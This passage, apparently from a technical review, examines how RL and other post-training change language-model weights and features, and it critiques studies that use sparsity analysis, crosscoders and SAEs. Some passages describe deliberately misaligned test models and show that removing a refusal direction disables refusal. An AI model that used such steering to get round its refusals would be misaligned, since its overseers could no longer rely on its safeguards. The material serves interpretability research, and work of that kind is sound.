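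The pretrained network's geometry then affects where the updates go, because changing the weights in some directions alters the outputs sharply and in others hardly at all. When KL divergence is limited, training can move the weights much further in the insensitive directions, so Zhu and colleagues expect updates to collect there. Finally, bfloat16 precision hides the small updates that fall elsewhere, so updates that are only concentrated in certain locations look sparse.

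The more the updates favour insensitive directions, the less the KL limit restricts the size of the weight change. If K is 0.0002 nats, for example, the weights can move by at most 0.02 when μ is 1, but by as much as 2 when μ is 0.0001. The theory is therefore better as an account of where updates tend to go than as a guarantee that the weights stay close to where they started.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, explain the concentration with a simpler measure. For each weight θᵢ, they compute

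Fᵢ = E[(∂ log π(y | x)/∂θᵢ)²]

where the average is over answers that the model samples from its own distribution π. They prove that the expected RL gradient for a weight is at most √Fᵢ times the typical spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. Weights that hardly affect the model's own answers therefore have small expected gradients, whatever the reward.

Many weights have a low Fᵢ because they affect all the plausible next tokens in a similar way. After "She drank a cup of", for example, a weight might raise the scores of all drinks by the same amount, which leaves the relative probabilities of "tea" and "coffee" unchanged. Such a weight can be important to the model and still receive little gradient.

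This helps explain how learning can be concentrated in a few weights even though almost all gradients are non-zero. Before further training, the 1% of weights in Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the highest Fᵢ included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fᵢ produced about 85% of the improvement from training every weight. Roughly 70% to 78% of the high-Fᵢ weights were still in that group at later checkpoints.

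A small gradient does not always mean a small weight change, because Adam rescales gradients. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not cover changes accumulated over a run, and they cite earlier evidence that the choice of optimiser strongly affects sparsity.

### Which patterns survive the correction

Zhu and colleagues report that RL preserves the strongest components of each weight matrix, avoids changing the weights that contribute most to those components, and changes similar locations in separate runs. The evidence for these patterns varies in strength because rounding can also affect where changes become visible.

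Singular value decomposition separates a weight matrix into components. Each component takes the amount of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and outputs the result along one output direction. The components with the largest singular values are called principal, and the list of all the singular values is called the matrix's spectrum.

Zhu and colleagues found that RL left the spectrum of singular values almost unchanged and rotated the principal directions only slightly, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. They found this in Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters and in the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model. Models trained with RL to use tools and models trained on human preferences also kept their spectra. Measuring the rotation matters because a matrix could keep all its singular values while its principal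 directions changed completely.

The comparison between RL and SFT is hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues matched the two 14-billion-parameter models roughly on mathematics scores, but not on the overall size of their weight changes. A small change cannot rotate the principal directions far, because the sine of the angle is at most the size of the change divided by the gap between the neighbouring singular values. RL may therefore preserve these directions mainly because it changes the weights less. The result is still good evidence that the principal components persist.

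Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each weight matrix from only its principal components and picked out the largest entries, which they call principal weights. RL changed these less often than chance, and small weights more often. Rounding alone could produce much of this pattern, because larger weights need larger updates before their stored values change. Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes small weights easier to change.

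A training experiment provides better evidence because it does not depend on which changes are visible. Zhu and colleagues trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, updating only the principal half of the weights, only the non-principal half, or all of them. After 320 steps, the versions averaged 53.8%, 55.4% and 57.4%, respectively, on four mathematics benchmarks. After 500 steps, they averaged 55.4%, 56.9% and 58.6%. The non-principal half therefore seems more useful for RL, but only by about 1.5 points.

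Different runs change some of the same weights, and the overlap is moderate but above chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting model with different data and RL algorithms. In one middle layer, for each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. This ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes also formed visible stripes along particular rows and columns. Within a single run, Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth update, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed in a typical matrix had already changed in an earlier update.

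Some of this overlap probably also comes from rounding. Runs with the same starting model have the same small weights, and updates to small weights are the most likely to survive rounding. To test whether the pretrained geometry caused the overlap, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the attention matrices in two layers of a Qwen3 model without changing its outputs, and in one of those layers they also reordered the attention heads. After RL, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere.

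They present this as strong causal evidence for the geometry explanation. It seems weaker, because the alterations also change which positions hold small weights, and a position in an altered matrix no longer corresponds to the same position in the original. The experiment shows that where weights change depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged, but it does not distinguish the effect of sensitivity from that of rounding.

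RL models can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* compared updates across RL models and found that they did not converge on shared directions, whereas the updates of SFT models did. The starting model seems to influence which weights RL changes more than how it changes them.

### What weight changes can tell us about features

Changing very few weights can create a new feature. In the two-dimensional model described earlier, the vertical axis starts out unused. A new feature would need one neuron that detects failed arithmetic checks, a weight that writes the neuron's output onto that axis, and another that lets a later layer read it. In a 7-billion-parameter model whose activations contain 4,096 numbers, such a neuron has a few thousand incoming weights, so training could build the feature by changing roughly one-millionth of the model's weights.

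Small changes to many weights can also have a large combined effect. Suppose a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.02 with a random sign. The total is typically about 1.3 in magnitude. If every weight moves to the next bfloat16 value in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 0.5, even though each weight changes by only 0.6%.

A dense change, on the other hand, can leave every feature intact. Multiplying all the weights in the final layer by 1.01 changes every one of them, even in bfloat16, but only makes the model slightly more confident in the tokens it already preferred. Neither the rotation used by Zhu and colleagues nor the swapped neurons described earlier changed the outputs.

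The spectrum is more informative than the number of changed weights. If a layer's principal directions persist, the features it relied on most probably persist too. The layer makes little use of directions with small singular values, so a new feature there would interfere least with existing ones. An update that avoids the principal directions could therefore be strengthening weak existing features or building new ones in directions the model had hardly used. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires examining the activations.

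## Comparing the features of base and chat models

Most comparisons of features before and after post-training use a base model and the chat model its developer made from it. Across these comparisons, the great majority of detectable features exist in both models. Estimates of how many features are new in the chat model vary, and much of the variation comes from the tools used. An early method found thousands of chat-only features in a small model, and a corrected version found 134.

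### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models, so researchers don't have to guess which entries correspond, as they would if they trained a separate SAE on each model. Researchers run both models on the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations at the same layer and token, h_base and h_chat.

1. An encoder turns the pair into one list of feature strengths. The strength of feature j is f_j = ReLU(e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + offset), where e_base and e_chat are vectors learned for that feature.
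2. Each feature also has two decoder vectors, d_base and d_chat. Adding up f_j d_base over all features, plus an offset, gives the reconstruction ĥ_base, and adding up f_j d_chat in the same way gives ĥ_chat.
3. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + μ Σ f_j (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

The double bars stand for the length (norm) of a vector, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The two models share the feature strengths, so any difference between them has to appear in the decoder vectors. If a feature is useless for reconstructing the base model, the penalty shrinks its d_base towards zero. Researchers therefore sort features by a norm ratio:

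½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) labels a feature base-only if the ratio is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9.

| ‖d_base‖ | ‖d_chat‖ | Norm ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | base-only |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | shared |
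| 0.1 | 2 | 0.975 | chat-only |
| 1 | 3 | 0.83 | none |

The last row is the reweighting example from the two-dimensional model described earlier, where training moved the activation at rough-draft tokens from (−1, 0) to (−3, 0).

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors because this pushes small vectors to zero much harder than penalizing the length of the concatenated vector would. For example, if a feature has a chat vector of length 1, adding a base vector of length 0.1 raises the sum of the lengths by 0.1, but raises the length of the concatenated vector by only 0.005. Pushing small vectors to zero makes model-specific features easier to spot, but it also turned out to create false ones.

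### The first comparison

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The norm ratios formed three clear groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were specific to each model, and the other 99% or so were shared. The two decoder vectors of a shared feature nearly always pointed the same way. For a few thousand shared features they did not, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses those old concepts in a new way.

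Some base-only features represented human-assistant conversations that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as cherry-picked, and they could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues examined why model-specific features are hard to interpret. In a smaller Claude model, these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, but a model-specific feature reduces it for only one. When the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, a model-specific feature therefore has to cover several concepts to reduce the error enough to be included. The researchers reproduced this effect with synthetic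 data, then lessened it by reserving about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for shared content and giving them a much weaker penalty. Most of the remaining model-specific features became interpretable and concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

The base and fine-tuned models had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. This would be surprising if post-training mainly added features. In a simulation, the same symmetry appeared when both models had the same features but activated them at different times.

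### Why shared features can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only.

They call the first one "complete shrinkage." In the reweighting example, the feature contributes 1 to the base activation and 3 to the chat activation. The penalty reduces each reconstructed contribution by μ/2, but not below zero. With μ = 2, the base contribution falls to 0 and the chat contribution to 2. The norm ratio is then 1, so the feature looks chat-only in the crosscoder, even though training only strengthened a feature the base model already had.

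In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. If both models represent a concept in the same direction with strength 1, one shared feature incurs a penalty of μ × (1 + 1). Two separate features, each with one decoder vector of length 1, incur the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature, even though it is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, each with a chat-only and a base-only vector whose cosine similarity was above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent some concepts identically but use them in different contexts.

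To detect both problems, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple β of its chat vector that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f_j d_chat − h_base‖²

The sum runs over many tokens. The test computes β_chat in the same way for the chat model and divides β_base by β_chat. In the simple case where a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β is that strength multiplied by the share of the feature's active tokens at which the concept is present. If the concept is present at 90% of those tokens in the chat model and 9% in the base model, the ratio is 0.1. A truly chat-specific feature should score near 0 and an equally shared one near 1.

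Computing the same quotient for different parts of the base activation shows which problem occurred. After complete shrinkage, the missing concept is in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct (the error), while after latent decoupling it is in the reconstruction, because other features supplied it. Minder and colleagues count a feature as chat-specific if the quotient is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The shrunken feature in the example has a quotient of 1/3 for the error, which is above 0.2, so it is not counted as chat-specific.

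Their remedy is to limit the number of active features with BatchTopK. Instead of penalizing decoder lengths, it keeps only the features with the largest values of f_j (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) in each batch of tokens, up to a fixed average number per token. Training no longer pushes small base vectors toward zero, and splitting a concept into two features uses two of the available places instead of one.

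They trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layers of several pairs of models. In this table, a chat-only feature counts as a clear false positive if its Latent Scaling quotient is above 0.6.

| Base and chat pair | Chat-only, original penalty | Clear false positives | Chat-only, BatchTopK | Clear false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
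| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |

Each Gemma crosscoder had 73,728 features. With BatchTopK, about one in 550 were labelled chat-only and five were labelled base-only, compared with 1,437 base-only features under the original penalty. The early counts of thousands of model-specific features therefore seem to have been mostly artifacts, at least in models of this size. No one appears to have repeated the test on Claude 3 Sonnet.

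The count of 134 new features also depends on the threshold, because presence in the base model is a matter of degree. In the same BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 features had both quotients below 0.2, and 979 had both below 0.4. The norm ratio ignores the direction of the vectors. Only 61% of the shared features in the BatchTopK crosscoder had base and chat vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% under the original penalty. Noise in the learned vectors could explain part of this difference, but some of the change that the original method labelled chat-only may now be in features labelled shared.

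### What the chat-only features represent

Many of the surviving features concern situations a chatbot faces. One is active when a user asks about the model's own experiences or feelings. Its activation strength was 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user, missing information, or a requested answer length. Several separate features relate to refusal, including one for harmful instructions and one for remarks based on stereotypes.

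About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A base model predictably lacks features there, since these markers have little or no role in ordinary text. Post-training had to teach the model what to do at those positions, and it seems to have concentrated a good deal of chat behaviour in them.

Minder and colleagues showed by intervention that these features affect the chat model's output. They added selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK features by norm ratio. Over the first nine tokens of a response (excluding the very first), adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the models, while adding the bottom half closed only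 6%. For features learned under the original penalty, the norm ratio did not predict which ones were influential.

All the features together closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses, and the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more. The dictionary is therefore missing much of what distinguishes a chat model, and we cannot determine how much of the missing part is new by counting dictionary entries.

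Even with better training, a crosscoder entry that has no base vector may not represent a new direction. In the earlier example of recombination, the model detects a slip and then moves the next token's activation to (−3, 0), along a direction it already used for rough drafts. The feature is not active in the base model at that token. The crosscoder therefore needs a separate entry with no base vector, and that entry passes Latent Scaling even though the direction is old. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish new features from old ones that have shifted to new contexts.

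In the BatchTopK crosscoder, none of the 134 chat-only features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any feature whose norm ratio was below 0.6. The chat-only features are therefore probably not exact copies of single directions that the base model used elsewhere. They could still be mixtures of several such directions, such as one for dangerous subjects and one for direct requests.

### Searching harder for small changes

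BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model, because the shared feature's total reduction is 1.2. When they selected active features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features, but the additional ones tended to be artifacts of latent decoupling.

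This bias matters most when training changes something narrow. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on ten models that researchers had trained to have a known behaviour. Two held a false belief, for example that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. One gave hints about a secret word, one had come to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers, and six had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice.

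Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of its dictionary for features that may differ between the models and adds a third error to the loss. This error is the squared gap between the actual difference in each pair of activations and the difference that these features predict. To make the differences larger, they also had both models read answers that one of the two had written.

Kassem and colleagues took the three features with the most extreme norm ratios in each model. They tested whether adding or subtracting these features changed the relevant behaviour, and whether the text that activated them matched that behaviour. In all ten models, the Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature that passed both tests. A crosscoder with reserved shared features, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed, did so in six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four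 or five. To check for false positives, Kassem and colleagues compared a Llama model with an identical copy of itself. Every ratio for the non-shared features was between 0.492 and 0.506.

The score of ten out of ten depends on a fairly generous standard. Steering the secret-word model produced caution and riddles but did not reveal the word, which appeared only in the text that most strongly activated the feature. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on the cat-loving model unless the prompt asked about animals. Still, the gap between ten and four is good evidence that an ordinary crosscoder can miss a change that obviously affects behaviour.

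The most relevant result came from steering the starting models, most of which were already chat models. Adding the false-belief feature made a starting model agree that bakers use 450°F, and adding the misalignment feature made starting models give harmful answers. The later layers could already respond to these directions, so the features are not strictly new, even though training was needed to activate them. The cat feature was less clear-cut because it made the starting model enthusiastic about animals in general.

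*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) presents a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. For each exclusive feature, it fixes the other model's decoder vector at zero, so the feature doesn't have to be useful to both models. On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but generally produced more false positives.

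Jiralerspong and Bricken used this method to compare models from different families. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with each feature produced the expected opinions. However, the method is poorly suited to measuring how much post-training changes a model, because the researcher chooses in advance what share of the dictionary is exclusive (5% in this case). Comparing a base model with its chat version would require a further test, such as Latent Scaling, to determine which exclusive features were real.

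### Using a base model's SAE on its chat version

If post-training leaves most features in place, an SAE trained on the base model should also work on the chat model. Galichin and colleagues tested this on six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They measured the share of variation in the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Switching the base model's input from web text to chat text raised this share by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model then added another 2% to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text, which is evidence that the features persist.

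The effect on predictions can be even smaller. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports a test that replaced activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with SAE reconstructions. The base model's SAE increased next-token prediction error only slightly more than an SAE trained on the chat model did, although its reconstructions were noticeably worse. The paper speculates that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds some chat-specific ones with little influence on the next token. That fits the results, but an average over all tokens can also hide features that matter a great deal in a few situations, such as refusals.

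*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that transfer depends on the model and its fine-tuning. Transfer failed for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma, which had unusually large weight differences between its base and chat versions. Researchers still rely on transfer in practice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with about 2.1 million features, trained on the GPT-4o base model, to analyse chats with post-trained versions.

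The base SAE may transfer to the chat model because the two models have nearly identical activations. Galichin and colleagues tested this by selecting tokens at which the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. At these tokens, the base SAE still captured part of what was specific to the chat model, but it represented the two activations with quite different features. Of the features active in either model at such a token, only 10% to 50% were active in both.

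Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones. The evidence for recombination seems strong, but it is harder to establish with this method that no new concepts were created. The SAE's reconstruction error at these tokens was 30% to 70% as large as the squared difference between the two models, so the SAE could easily have missed a new feature.

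Galichin and colleagues' study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B has the same strength and weakness. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls refusal in chat models. Galichin and colleagues ranked the base SAE's features by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only 5 features appeared in the top 64 of both rankings. The team then used each set of top features to approximate the refusal direction.

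| | 64 features chosen from the chat model | 64 features chosen from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removing the direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding the direction | about 50% | under 5% |

Removing the approximation built from the chat model's features disabled refusal about as well as removing the true direction. Directions in the base model's dictionary are therefore enough to control refusal, and the chat model activates them on requests where the base model mostly did not. But the approximation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 0.51, so it captures only about 26% of that direction's squared length. Old features account for much of the control over refusal, but a new one may also contribute.

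### Toxic neurons after DPO

Studies of individual neurons avoid the problem of choosing a dictionary. Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO makes a pretrained model less toxic, and argued that the neurons that promote toxic language remain but become less active because of small weight changes in earlier layers, so the model bypasses an ability it still has. This has become a standard example of post-training that suppresses an ability without removing it.

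*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested on several models whether lower activation of toxic neurons fully explains DPO's effect. The researchers identified the MLP neurons whose output vectors lay closest to a direction associated with toxicity and kept those that promote toxic words, which were fewer than 0.05% of the neurons. They then set only these neurons in the pre-DPO model to their post-DPO activations. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

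So Lee and colleagues' account is incomplete. Most of DPO's effect comes from changes outside the few dampened neurons. But the later result doesn't suggest that DPO removed the toxic neurons or created new features to counteract them, since many small adjustments to existing neurons could have the same effect.

### Can these comparisons say anything about RL?

Chat models have usually been through SFT as well as preference training, so none of the comparisons between base and chat models can show that RL caused a change. SFT could easily teach many of the features described above, since imitating example conversations requires a model to recognise template tokens and questions about itself, and the examples often include refusals. The DPO study isolates preference training, but DPO is not on-policy. Separating the effects of RL from those of SFT requires checkpoints from before and after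 RL, which some later crosscoder studies use.

Minder and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model, which was trained with RL, with its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their BatchTopK crosscoder found no feature exclusive to the RL-trained model, although RL had changed more than 60% of the stored weights in the ProRL models that Zhu and colleagues examined. A crosscoder with the original penalty produced 59 apparently exclusive features, but 58 of them were clear false positives.

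This result is a reason not to infer new features from changed weights, but it is weak evidence that RL created none. Minder and colleagues also found no exclusive features when they used BatchTopK to compare a Gemma chat model with a version fine-tuned for medicine. Both starting models had already made the large shift from web text to conversation or written reasoning during earlier post-training, so the remaining changes may have been of the narrow kind that ordinary crosscoders often miss. The crosscoder for the ProRL pair was trained on chat logs and a public collection of mathematical reasoning, so it could have missed a feature that is active mainly in the RL model's own answers.

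## Features and attention heads changed by reinforcement learning alone

Studies that compare a model immediately before and after an RL run mostly find that the trained model uses existing features and attention heads more, or at different moments. Some also report features or heads that were inactive before RL and active afterwards, and one concludes that RL built such features from scratch. But inactivity before RL doesn't show that a feature was absent, because a model can contain a feature that it rarely uses.

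### When a feature counts as new

To show that RL has created a new feature in a real model, researchers would need evidence that:

1. the trained model uses the direction, so that removing it changes behaviour more than removing a random direction does;
2. the starting model's activations carry no information along it, even when the starting model reads the trained model's answers;
3. this remains true when a prompt, such as a few worked examples, brings out related behaviour in the starting model;
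4. adding the direction to the starting model, at the strength it has in the trained model, does not produce the behaviour.

Most claims of new features rest on much less evidence, only that the feature was inactive while the starting model was working as usual. If a model seldom checks its answers, a feature for checking will seldom be active and will look absent until someone gives the model text that contains checking.

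Recombination can also be mistaken for a new feature. In the two-dimensional example, setting the base model's activation to (−3, 0) would already have raised the chance of "wait" to 50%, but a simple comparison of activity after a slip would suggest that the feature was new.

The fourth condition is less informative near the output, because a direction in a late layer that points towards the line-break token will produce line breaks even if the model never used it. A successful injection in a middle layer is better evidence that the model already had the feature. A failed injection does not prove that the model lacked the feature, because some features take values that change from token to token, and a constant cannot replace them.

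### SFT and RL on the same problems

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared RL with SFT in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* They trained two copies each of the base models Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, using a reward for correct final answers and no KL penalty, and the other with SFT on correct solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model.

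The 4-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems, rose from 26.0% to 77.0% with RL and to 68.4% with SFT. On SciQ, a set of science questions, RL raised the score from 78.5% to 89.5%, while SFT lowered it to 51.8%.

Shi and colleagues then trained crosscoders on the models' middle layers. For each feature, they computed the trained model's share of the total decoder length:

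‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_trained‖)

Here the length of a vector is the sum of its entries' absolute values. A share of 0.5 means the two models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means it is specific to the trained model. With both training methods, most features had a share close to 0.5. SFT also produced many features with shares above 0.8, some close to 1, and a group near 0 that the SFT model had apparently stopped using. RL produced very few features at either extreme.

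Features from two separate crosscoders cannot be matched one to one, so Shi and colleagues also trained a single crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together. Again, many features belonged mainly to the SFT model and few to the RL model. They found a similar contrast between SFT and RL in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

They attribute the contrast entirely to the training method, but the learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. That alone would let the SFT model's weights move much further. The text used to train the crosscoders may also have favoured SFT. Half of it was reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which probably resembles the solutions the SFT model imitated more than it resembles the RL model's own answers. A feature active mainly in the RL model's answers would have been unlikely to enter the dictionary.

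The crosscoders also used the original penalty, which can make a strengthened feature look exclusive to one model. Shi and colleagues report no check for this, so the SFT result is a poor count of new features. The RL result is less affected because this error usually adds false exclusive features, and it is decent evidence that RL created few prominent features in the middle layer. However, an ordinary crosscoder can miss narrow features.

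The evidence about timing is weaker. Shi and colleagues trained a new crosscoder at each of five checkpoints and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. The SFT lists stayed fairly stable, while the RL lists shared almost no features between consecutive checkpoints until late in training. They conclude that RL keeps reorganising the model's features. But if nearly every RL feature has a share close to 0.5, small errors in the learned vectors can determine which 50 rank highest. Matching features across separately trained crosscoders is also unreliable, as they acknowledge.

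### Do 50 features explain why RL generalises?

Shi and colleagues also used five multiple-choice benchmarks to look for features that could explain why RL on mathematics improved answers to other questions.

1. They collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right.
2. At the final token, they measured how much stronger each feature was in the RL model than in the base model, averaged over these questions.
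3. For each benchmark, they kept the features whose average difference was more than 20% of the largest one.
4. They kept only the features that passed on all five benchmarks.

This left 50 features for the Qwen3 model and 16 for the Qwen2.5 model. Setting these features to zero in the RL models made them fail between 14.0% and 46.2% of the selected questions, depending on the benchmark and model. Setting the features to a high constant value in the base models made them answer correctly between 12.5% and 55.6% of the selected questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that a small set of features controls generalisation.

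The choice of questions inflates these effects. On the selected questions, the RL model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so a disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and an intervention makes it guess at random. It will now get about 10 of the 40 questions it had failed right, a gain of 25 percentage points on those questions, while its overall score falls from 60% to about 25%.

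This table shows the share of questions that amplification fixed and the share that random guessing would fix. Shi and colleagues did not use LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features.

| Benchmark | Options | Random guessing | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 25% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 36.0% | 24.4% |
| HeadQA | 4 or 5 | 20–25% | 21.2% | 14.3% |
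| SciQ | 4 | 25% | 38.0% | 55.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | usually 4 | about 25% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| LogiQA | 4 | 25% | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The gains on SciQ and ARC-Challenge are larger than guessing would explain, so the features may well have a real effect there. But on LogiQA and PIQA, the only benchmarks that weren't used to choose the features, amplifying them did no better than guessing. Amplifying random features and scoring the models on every question would show how much of the effect is real, but Shi and colleagues report neither.

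Some of RL's improvement on these benchmarks may also come from handling the question format better. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, almost exactly what guessing would give, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6%. The smaller model probably had some common sense knowledge. RL raised its score to 50.5%, perhaps mostly by making it use what it already knew. Shi and colleagues interpret their amplification results similarly. They argue that the base model has the relevant knowledge and circuitry but does not normally activate it, which would mean that the 50 features are not new.

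### Tracking one dictionary through an RL run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated formatting from reasoning more directly in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics and rewarded an answer only if it was correct and appeared in a required wrapper, such as answer tags. The starting model had already been post-trained, so the study isolates the effects of the later RL run but does not show how the model differs from its base model.

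The Fixed-SAE Track method avoids matching features across dictionaries by training one SAE on activations pooled from 13 checkpoints, including the starting model. The SAE has 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. It is then frozen and applied to each checkpoint. Unlike an SAE trained only on the starting model, it can include features that form during RL. The strength of such a feature would be zero at the first checkpoint and rise later.

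Du and colleagues define a feature's drift as the change in its average strength between the first and last checkpoints. They measured it at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. This has the advantage that every checkpoint received the same text, but it would not detect a feature that becomes active only during a long solution.

About ten features accounted for most of the drift, and the largest changes were in the late layers:

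| Layer (of 28) | Largest drift |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.013 |
| 13 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.017 |
| 24 | 0.032 |
| 27 | 0.060 |

The changes from RL should grow somewhat with depth, because small changes accumulate in the residual stream and the last layers are closest to the token choices that RL rewards.

It is harder to judge whether the drift was small. Another table in the paper lists drifts of up to 0.47 and 0.81 at layer 27 for two GRPO runs, and Du and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also report that the overlap between the sets of features active before and after training fell to 0.716, where 1 means identical sets. With 32 active features in each set, that means they shared about 27.

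The dictionary is also incomplete, leaving 52.1% of the activation variance unexplained at the start and 53.9% at the end. The small increase suggests that RL did not move the activations far outside the dictionary, but a new feature could easily be in the unexplained half. Du and colleagues describe a synthetic test, using features known in advance, to check whether RL can create new ones, but their paper contains no results from it.

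### Formatting came first

The features that RL strengthened were active mainly on arithmetic operators, the delimiters around mathematical notation, and breaks between paragraphs or steps. The features it weakened were active on the objects and units in a problem and on connecting text. Features that rose with the reward also mostly concerned formatting. Du and colleagues found that RL strengthened similar kinds of features in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

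To test whether these features mattered, the researchers added the strengthened directions to the starting model's activations at layer 27. They scored each answer twice, once requiring the wrapper and once accepting a correct answer in any format. The confidence intervals imply that the test used about 120 problems.

| | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Used the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
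| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| RL model | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the entire gain under the strict score. According to the paper's summary, steering recovers about 80% of RL's gain, but in the table steering adds 14.2 points and RL adds 12.5. Adding random directions did not have the same effect. The differences in the any-format column are too small to distinguish from chance, so this short RL run mainly taught the model to present answers it could already find.

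The experiment is less informative about the features themselves because layer 27 is at or next to the end of a 28-layer model, where an added direction acts almost directly on token probabilities. The result shows that making certain formatting tokens more likely is enough to reproduce the gain, but not that earlier layers of the starting model could already respond to these features.

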